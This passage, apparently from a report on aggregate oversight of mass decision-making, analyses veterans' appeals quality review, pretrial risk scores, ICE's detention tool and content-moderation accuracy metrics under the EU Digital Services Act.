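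Drafts were selected for review at random, so the program served as an unplanned experiment. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, in which 5–10% of drafts had been reviewed. Review did not lead to fewer appeals or reversals, and with so many cases the researchers could rule out any appreciable effect.

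This result is much stronger evidence than Social Security's falling remand rate, but on a narrower question. The study compared reviewed and unreviewed drafts from the same judges. If the memos had taught judges to write better decisions in general, both groups would have improved equally and the difference would still have been zero. The study shows that checking individual drafts failed to protect those cases, but it is weaker evidence about whether feedback on a pattern of errors helps.

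*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the program "failed on its own terms". David Ames, a former chief of the office that ran it, told Stanford's economic policy institute that his attorneys were producing an "essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". His involvement, unlike Ray's, is a reason to give his account more weight, since he was criticizing work he had once supervised.

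### When the accuracy target defeats the review

Ames was referring to the Board's accuracy rate, the share of reviewed drafts in which the attorneys found no error. For more than a decade, the Board told Congress that this rate was between 91% and 95%. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the institute's account of the study, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the decisions that reviewers had passed as error-free and veterans then appealed.

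Ho and colleagues attribute the failure to the program's design, which gave it two conflicting purposes. Correcting errors required the attorneys to find as many as they could. But every error they recorded lowered the accuracy rate, which the Board reported to the people who decided its budget. The Board resolved the conflict by counting errors very deferentially. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

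GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (November 2023) describes a later version of the program with much the same features. The attorneys look only for errors the Board describes as "undebatable", and most of the team must agree on an error before they tell a judge about it. In 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts in the Board's newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against the Board's target of 92%. Over the previous few years the court had sent back about 80% of the decisions it received.

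These figures contradict each other less than they seem to. The Board replied that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If they appeal 8% and the court returns 80% of those, it returns about 6 in every 100 Board decisions. The Board added that most remands come from agreements between the two sides' lawyers, and that the court reverses it outright only one or two dozen times a year. About three-quarters of the reasons for remand concern how well the Board explained its findings, so some of those decisions may have reached the right result.

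But veterans also leave some wrong decisions unappealed, so the 6 in 100 is not an error rate. And a review that counts only undebatable errors will miss many inadequate explanations, because whether an explanation is adequate is usually debatable. Inadequate explanations are the most common cause of remands, so a review that misses many of them can't do much to reduce remands.

GAO found other weaknesses that would undermine any program of aggregate oversight:

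- One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work.
- The Board had lost the original error counts for two of the four years GAO examined.
- Judges could ignore the attorneys' memos, and the Board didn't record whether they corrected the errors before sending decisions to veterans.
- Cases in which a judge ruled on something outside the Board's jurisdiction fell from about 20% of all errors to 4% in a year, and officials didn't know why.

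The Board has fixed some of this. According to GAO, by July 2025 a second official was certifying the calculation, and judges had to say whether they would correct each error. The Board now also reports the share who say yes as a "compliance rate". This rate is based on what judges say they have done or will do, so it could be high even if some errors still reach veterans. The Board has also renamed its accuracy rate a "quality assurance rate". As of March 2025, it had not yet given GAO a written plan for studying the causes of its most common errors.

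The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose the clinics' managers promised that the model would miss no more than 5% of urgent messages, and they ask the physicians to confirm it. In a typical week the model misses 7 of 100. If the physicians decide that 3 of the 7 were debatable and count only clear errors, the miss rate drops to 4 of 97, or 4.1%. The clinics then meet their target even though no patient's wait is shorter, and nobody has a reason to call the vendor.

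One protection is to have people who aren't responsible for meeting the target count the errors. Another is to report debatable errors as a separate figure instead of dropping them. The clinics could also copy the comparison that exposed the Board's accuracy rate by asking a physician from elsewhere to read a random sample of the messages their own reviewers had passed. If that physician rejects many of them, the reviewers' standard is too lenient.

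### What happens when judges override a risk score

The reviewers at both agencies were checking human decisions, but in pretrial release, judges check predictions made by software. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial and whether to require money bail. Many American courts give the judge a score, based on facts such as age and criminal record, that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The judge may disregard the score.

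Kentucky made pretrial risk scores mandatory in 2011. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million of the state's criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations that went with the scores, about 90% of defendants would have been released without posting money. Judges allowed this at the first decision for only 29%. The law changed how judges set bail, but it led to only a small increase in releases, and the change faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes rose along with the releases. The gradual return to old habits was visible in several years of data, but a judge would have had trouble noticing it from the day's cases.

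It is hard to tell whether the judges or the scores were right, because when a judge jails someone whom the tool would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang worked around this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) by studying a court system that assigned cases to judges almost at random. They used the behavior of defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate what similar defendants jailed by stricter judges would have done if released.

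"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to highly salient events.

Results can separate the two groups, though only slowly, and override rates can't. Suppose a judge releases 100 people whom the tool would have detained, and 20 of them miss court, compared with an expected 15% of similar defendants. A judge whose overrides did no harm would still get a result at least that bad about one time in ten by chance.

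Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of a widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment. Staff calculated the score for every case, but judges saw it or not depending on whether the case number was odd or even. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analyzed the first 1,891 cases in 2023 and found that seeing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterward. In a later analysis, Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others found that the score didn't make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. They also estimated that following the algorithm alone would have given worse results than leaving the decision to the judge.

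That last finding seems to conflict with Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's. The two studies covered different places and algorithms, and they measured errors differently, so both may be right. A court can't tell from either study whether its own judges should override its tool. It would have to measure this locally, and Dane County's design is a good way to do so. The design also raises fewer ethical problems than most trials, because a judge still decides every case.

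### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using software called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide around 2013. When officers arrested someone for an immigration violation, the software scored the person's danger to the public and risk of flight, then recommended whether to detain or release them. An officer made the decision and a supervisor could review it, so individual cases had two levels of oversight.

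In 2017 ICE changed the software so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained records through a freedom of information lawsuit and compared outcomes for people the tool had rated low-risk. ICE's New York office released about 47% of them between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019.

No single file could have shown this, because ICE had detained more than half of the low-risk people even before the change, so one more recommendation to detain looked ordinary. But it didn't take many files to see the pattern. At the earlier detention rate of 53%, the chance that ten low-risk people in a row would all be detained was 0.53¹⁰, or about 1 in 570.

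The pattern was also unusually easy to measure, because it required only counting releases, not deciding which detentions were mistakes. An output rate, the most basic panel on the clinics' dashboard, would have revealed the change within days.

But a dashboard inside the agency would probably not have helped, because the agency had made the change itself. An internal reviewer who compared the results with what managers now intended might have found nothing wrong. It took outsiders with access to the totals to show that the results had departed from what the law required. In March 2020 a federal judge in New York ordered the local office to stop applying what the plaintiffs called a no-release policy and to consider each person individually. ACUS recommends that agencies consider publishing their case data, with identifying details removed, so that outside researchers can study it.

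### Does measuring judges threaten their independence?

Judges have objected to statistical oversight for as long as agencies have practiced it. They are supposed to decide each case on its facts and the law, without pressure to reach any particular result. A judge who knows someone is watching their approval rate may start to deny claims to look normal.

The fear has some basis in history. In 1980 Congress told Social Security to review more of its judges' decisions, and the agency began with the judges who approved the most claims. It did not give the same attention to judges who denied the most, so the pressure was only toward denial. An association of the judges sued, and in 1984 a federal court found that the practice had created an atmosphere of tension and unfairness. The court ordered no remedy because the agency had already changed its practice. Social Security later issued a rule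 that it would not choose cases for possible correction based on which judge or hearing office had decided them.

In 2019, France made it a crime to use judges' names in published rulings to analyze or predict their decisions. The ban protects judges from crude rankings, but it also prevents anyone outside the courts from finding out whether similar people get different results from different judges.

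The Board of Veterans' Appeals objected similarly in 2023, when GAO recommended that it study how consistent its judges were. The Board said it would be inappropriate to force consistency on judges, and that the law should apply differently to different facts. GAO answered that it wasn't asking the Board to change any decision. A large gap between judges might only reflect differences in their cases, but it might also mean that some had misunderstood a rule, and the Board couldn't know which without studying the gap. As of March 2025, the two sides still disagreed.

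GAO's argument is stronger, partly because the Board already puts pressure on its judges by considering how many decisions each one issues when it evaluates their performance. Similarly, Social Security sent its judges about 1,330 written orders to improve their work between 2007 and 2016; 95% of them concerned timeliness and about 2% concerned following policy. It is hard to see why counting judges' legal errors would compromise their independence if counting their decisions does not.

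Still, how an agency uses the figures matters a great deal, and Social Security and ACUS have worked out several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Choose cases for correction by neutral, announced criteria, never by the judge's name | Targeting judges whose results managers dislike |
| Review whether the judge followed the required steps, instead of how often they approve claims | Pressure toward a particular outcome |
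| Carry out focused reviews of a judge only after decisions are final, and leave those decisions alone | Interference in a live case |
| Keep review findings out of evaluation and discipline | Judges deciding with their careers in mind |
| Protect reviewers from the people whose work they review | Findings that spare colleagues |

Social Security also doesn't start a focused review based on an approval rate alone; there must be another sign, such as an unusual number of decisions or frequent hearings with the same representative. Hearing many cases from one representative can indicate serious wrongdoing. In 2017 a retired Social Security judge went to prison for scheming with a lawyer to fraudulently obtain benefits for thousands of claimants.

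The safeguard about discipline is the hardest to keep. Social Security put a judge on leave and asked for the judge's removal after two focused reviews and a regional one found that the judge was still not following policy. It would be strange for an agency to do nothing after learning that a judge kept misapplying the law, but other judges could reasonably conclude from the case that a focused review may put their jobs at risk.

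Overseers can measure a model as closely as they like, and compare every version with the last, without threatening judicial independence. But figures on how often each judge follows a risk score could easily become pressure to follow it, which would discourage the one judge in ten whose overrides improve on the algorithm. A court could avoid this by privately showing judges how their own overrides turned out and publishing only court-wide totals. Totals for one office were enough to expose the change in ICE's detention tool.

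## Evidence from content moderation

Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts break a platform's rules and what to do about them, happens on a scale that no court or benefits agency approaches. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites TikTok's report of 259 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative in the European Union in the second half of 2025. At that rate, TikTok takes about as many actions every ten hours as the study of the Board of Veterans' Appeals covered in 15 years. TikTok handled 91% of its actions in the EU's public moderation database by fully automated means.

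### Douek and Klonick

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulators wrongly picture moderation as something like a court, where moderators apply written rules to one post after another. That picture leads regulators to give users ever more rights to individual review, which Douek calls "accountability theatre". An appeal may restore one photograph that software mistook for pornography, but the software will make the same mistake with the next one. The most important decisions come earlier, such as how sensitive to make the software. Douek therefore describes moderation as "mass speech administration" and wants regulators to oversee how platforms design and run the whole system.

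In an earlier article, *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) described a shift from treating each post as a matter of individual rights to balancing interests across the system. This means accepting that some decisions will be wrong and choosing which mistakes to prefer. The invented clinics made the same kind of choice when they decided that one missed urgent message was as bad as 50 false alarms.

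Klonick, in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that no scholars hold the view Douek attacks. Douek had based the "standard picture" on eight works without explaining the choice, and several of them describe moderation as a system. One is a 2018 article in which Klonick wrote that software did the vast majority of moderation without active human decisions. Klonick also argues that if moderation is a system, individual decisions are parts of it, so nobody can understand the system while ignoring them. Treating the two approaches as alternatives could also cause users to lose the procedural protections that advocates have won.

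Klonick was defending work that Douek had criticized, but the logical objection doesn't depend on who is right about that work. Even if the objection is right, much of Douek's argument still holds. Individual appeals can reveal a faulty rule, but the rule gets fixed only if someone collects the results and has the power to change it.

### Measuring what users see

Some platforms measure *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to posts breaking a given rule. If 1 in 1,000 posts breaks a rule but those posts get 5% of views, the prevalence is 5%. Prevalence reflects what users see better than a count of posts does.

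*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates this prevalence every day. Software samples popular and risky-looking posts more heavily, then weights the results to correct for this. A language model labels the sample, following instructions that policy experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest relies on the model for a new policy, the model's labels must be close enough to those of human experts.

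Small labeling errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million views go to violating posts. A labeler that catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless views will count 900 real violations and 999 false ones, nearly double the true number. A standard correction is

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

where *f* is the labeler's false positive rate and *r* is its recall. Here that gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which is right. But if Pinterest had estimated *f* as 0.12%, the corrected figure would be about 0.08%, more than a fifth too low.

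In many policy areas, according to Dobi and colleagues, daily changes in the prevalence estimate come less from sampling error than from unclear rules, labeling mistakes and changes in what people post. An alert therefore starts an investigation, in which software relabels the same posts and experts check the ones that affected the estimate most. When a widely seen violation keeps appearing in the samples, experts decide whether the policy is ambiguous, a new kind of abuse has appeared, or the labeler is wrong. This division of labor suits aggregate oversight because software does the counting and people who know the rules explain the result. However, Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence levels confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether they are acceptable.

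Prevalence also doesn't count harmless posts that a platform has removed. To find these, platforms have a second reviewer check a sample of decisions. The result depends partly on the reviewer, because moderators often disagree. *Venire* (2024) cites two audits in which moderators disagreed at rates as high as 16% and 23%. Language models don't solve this problem, since the six that *The Gray Area* (2026) tested on moderation decisions from Reddit did worse on the cases that moderators disputed.

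### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Successful appeals are easier to count. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, about 30% of the decisions that users contested through the platforms' own complaint systems. The 30% covers only contested decisions, so it doesn't measure how often platforms make the wrong decision overall.

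Two hypothetical platforms each remove 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. One makes appealing easy and the other makes it hard. Both decide every appeal correctly.

| | Easy appeals | Hard appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong removals | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 18,000 | 900 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 22% | 53% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 5% | 1% |
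| Actual error rate | 10% | 10% |

The platforms make the same number of mistakes, but the one where appealing is hard looks more than twice as bad on the third row and five times as good on the fourth, because both measures depend on who chooses to appeal.

Reversals can still set a minimum for the share of removals that were wrong. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that each reversal is a removal the platform has conceded was wrong. Suppose both invented platforms had promised in advance that no more than 3% of removals would be wrong. The platform with easy appeals has reversed 5%, so it has broken its promise, whatever the users who did not appeal would have said. This conclusion would fail only if at least 40% of the reversals were not real admissions of error, for instance because the platform restored posts out of goodwill. The other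 platform's 1% reversal rate does not show whether it kept its promise.

User reports give a similar limit on recall. If they lead the platform to remove another 20,000 posts that its software had left up, the software's recall is at most 100,000 out of 120,000, or 83%. The limit will be too low unless the 100,000 includes every correct removal of that kind of content, by whatever route.

The three authors work at Meta, and they did not test their theory on any platform's records. They acknowledge its main weakness, which is that the platform controls the inputs. A platform that granted fewer appeals would look better even if it corrected no mistakes. The method can therefore show that a platform missed its target, but not that it met it.

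### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 15 requires providers that use automated moderation to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. Under a template that took effect in July 2025, providers report accuracy, precision and recall, and the method used to calculate them.

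Agarwal and colleagues identify two gaps in these rules. The DSA doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could base it on the share of decisions that users failed to overturn. Reversals could then never contradict the accuracy figure, because both would measure the same thing. The DSA also requires platforms to publish results but not to set a target in advance (an "intended pattern", in the terms used for the clinics).

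The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures from eight platforms. The last column below is calculated from those figures and estimates what share of the content each platform tested had broken its rules:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
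| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

For TikTok, a recall of 93.8% means that the software catches 938 of every 1,000 violating posts and misses 62. A precision of 97.6% means that it also removes about 23 harmless posts, which brings the total to 85 mistakes. If accuracy is 91.8%, those mistakes are 8.2% of all the posts tested, so the test covered about 1,037 posts for every 1,000 violations.

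TikTok probably measured its software on content that was already under suspicion, because a 96% violation rate is implausibly high for everything people post there. Facebook's figures fit a set in which violations are rare, so its perfect accuracy is weak evidence that its software detects them well.

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same decisions. With its precision and recall, the software would make about 111 mistakes for every 1,000 violating posts. Even if the test included no other harmless posts, accuracy would be about 90%, well above the 84% it reported. (The estimates for the other platforms would shift if their overall figures are averages over countries or languages.)

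The template may have contributed to the confusion. It calls for recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on violations that the software didn't remove. The gap between YouTube's recall for ordinary content (0.15%) and for ads (99.96%) may reflect an unusual definition of recall as well as any difference in performance.

The breakdown by language was also uneven. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, X covered seven, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. A figure for Belgium can't show whether software works worse in Dutch than in French, just as the clinics' overall recall didn't show the fault in Spanish.

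These figures therefore can't show which platform moderates best, but they might show whether one platform is improving, if it keeps the same definitions and tests the same kind of content. Comparing the number of actions is also risky, although the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that the new format makes volumes easy to compare across platforms. For ordinary content, YouTube reported 30 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, while the EU's database contains only about 170,000. X reported 21 million and submitted none to the database.

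### Setting the scope instead of judging each post

Moderators can direct software without reviewing every decision it makes. In one approach, called *conditional delegation*, people decide in advance which kinds of cases to leave to a model. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a randomized experiment. Participants looked at comments and the model's predictions, then wrote keyword rules for when to trust the model. The experiment used one set of comments that resembled the model's training data and one that did not, to test whether people could find the areas where an unreliable model still worked well.

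The results were promising, because people's rules could improve on the performance of the model alone. However, someone still has to handle every comment the rules don't cover. A rule may also stop working when people start using a word differently, so moderators would need to keep checking samples of the comments they had delegated.

ModSandbox, which Jean Song and colleagues presented in 2023, lets moderators test a rule before it affects anyone. Many Reddit communities use AutoModerator, a tool that removes posts matching rules the moderators write. Moderators told the researchers they couldn't predict what a new rule would do or work out how to fix a bad one. ModSandbox runs the rule on existing posts, points out those it may have wrongly caught or missed, and highlights the part of the rule responsible. In a comparative study, it helped moderators find possible mistakes quickly and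 improve their rules. It relies on predictions to find likely mistakes, so it can miss some.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors had a larger and longer trial of this kind of control. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a service of the same name that estimated how likely each edit was to be damaging and let editors, and the people who built tools for them, choose the threshold. They could ask for the threshold that caught at least 75% of damaging edits with the fewest edits to review, and ORES would return the expected results. On English Wikipedia, that threshold flagged about 120 of every 1,000 edits, including about 26 of the roughly 34 that were damaging.

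A precision of 22% is fine for a list that volunteers will read but far too low for a program that undoes edits automatically. Different tools could therefore use the same model with different thresholds, each set according to how much harm a mistake would do.

Volunteer editors on Italian Wikipedia also found a fault in ORES by collecting edits it had wrongly flagged and sorting them into groups. One group consisted of corrections to the verb "to have". The model treated "ha" as laughter, a sign of careless writing, but in Italian it means "has". Once the developers knew this, they could correct the model. Finding the fault took people who knew Italian and looked at many mistakes together, because a single mistaken flag would have revealed little and an overall error rate would not have identified the word.

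This is one of the best examples of aggregate oversight by people without special training in machine learning, but it is a case history, with no comparison group to show how often editors missed faults or chose poor thresholds. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since replaced ORES with a newer system.

### Writing policies for language models

Moderators can now have a language model apply a written policy to each post. Changing the rules may take only a new sentence, but a policy can't cover every case. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), which examines how models treat slurs that communities have reclaimed, notes that the model has to decide whatever the wording leaves open.

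Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, developed a way to find ambiguous wording before using a policy:

1. An expert writes the policy.
2. A language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
3. An AI labeling tool applies both versions to the same posts.
4. Experts read only the posts on which the labels differ, and use them to clarify the policy.

They repeated this until the two sets of labels reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect. The method saves a lot of reading, but agreement between the two versions shows only that the tool interprets the policy consistently. If the tool misinterprets both versions in the same way, nobody will read the posts it gets wrong. Reading a random sample of the posts on which the labels agree would catch some of these mistakes.

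The team used the resulting policies to train a small model. In the team's own tests, the small model scored 0.91 on hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The small model scored only 0.73 on harassment, so a method that works for one policy may not work for another.

People without this experience find revision harder. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build filters by labeling examples, writing rules or instructing a language model. Instructing the model produced good filters fastest and caught the most unwanted content. But precision leveled off or fell as people continued, because they tended to add instructions for new kinds of unwanted content instead of narrowing existing ones. Moderators who revise a policy this way could gradually make it remove more harmless posts.

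A growing set of test cases may help people refine the instructions they give a model. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants acted as policy designers for a new platform. One version of the software let them add test comments by hand. The other also generated new comments and searched for ones similar to those the model had got wrong. This second version helped participants refine their instructions more systematically.

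*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that volunteer moderators learn what their community wants partly by applying its rules and debating hard cases. It warns that if a model takes over that work, moderators may eventually lose the knowledge they need to write good rules, and may start to write rules that suit the model instead of the community. The paper reports no experiment, and the studies above were too short to test its argument. Like the clinics' physicians, moderators could guard against the loss by continuing to decide some cases themselves.

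### What the Oversight Board learned from single cases

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review some of its moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its broader recommendations do not.

In *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2021), the Board considered an Instagram post from Brazil that used photographs to show signs of breast cancer. Meta's rules allowed such images, but its software had removed the post as nudity, even though the words "breast cancer" appeared on it in Portuguese. The Board could tell from this one post that the software had failed to account for text in an image and that nobody had checked the removal beforehand, but not how many similar posts had been removed. It therefore recommended that Meta continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals, and publish how many it made under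 each rule and what share it later reversed. Meta later improved its detection of breast cancer content, and over 30 days in 2023 the changes sent human reviewers a few thousand posts that software would previously have removed.

Reviewing more cases would not have given the Board an error rate, because it selects cases for their importance. In Europe, the DSA now lets users take a platform's decision to certified outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026), although their rulings are not binding. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the platform decisions in the cases they closed, according to Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues. This isn't an error rate either, because users choose which disputes to bring.

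The Board's *Colombian police cartoon* decision (2022) shows that a single case can expose a fault in how a platform uses its own data. Meta had wrongly added a cartoon criticizing police violence to a bank of banned images, and software then removed every matching post it found. Although 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board, because successful appeals restored individual posts without prompting anyone to review the banned image.

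The Board recommended that Meta reassess any banned image with a high rate of successful appeals, and publish error rates for its image banks. Identifying a wrongly banned image this way would take very few appeals. If users normally won 10% of appeals against removals of a correctly banned image, the probability of five successful appeals in a row would be 1 in 100,000.
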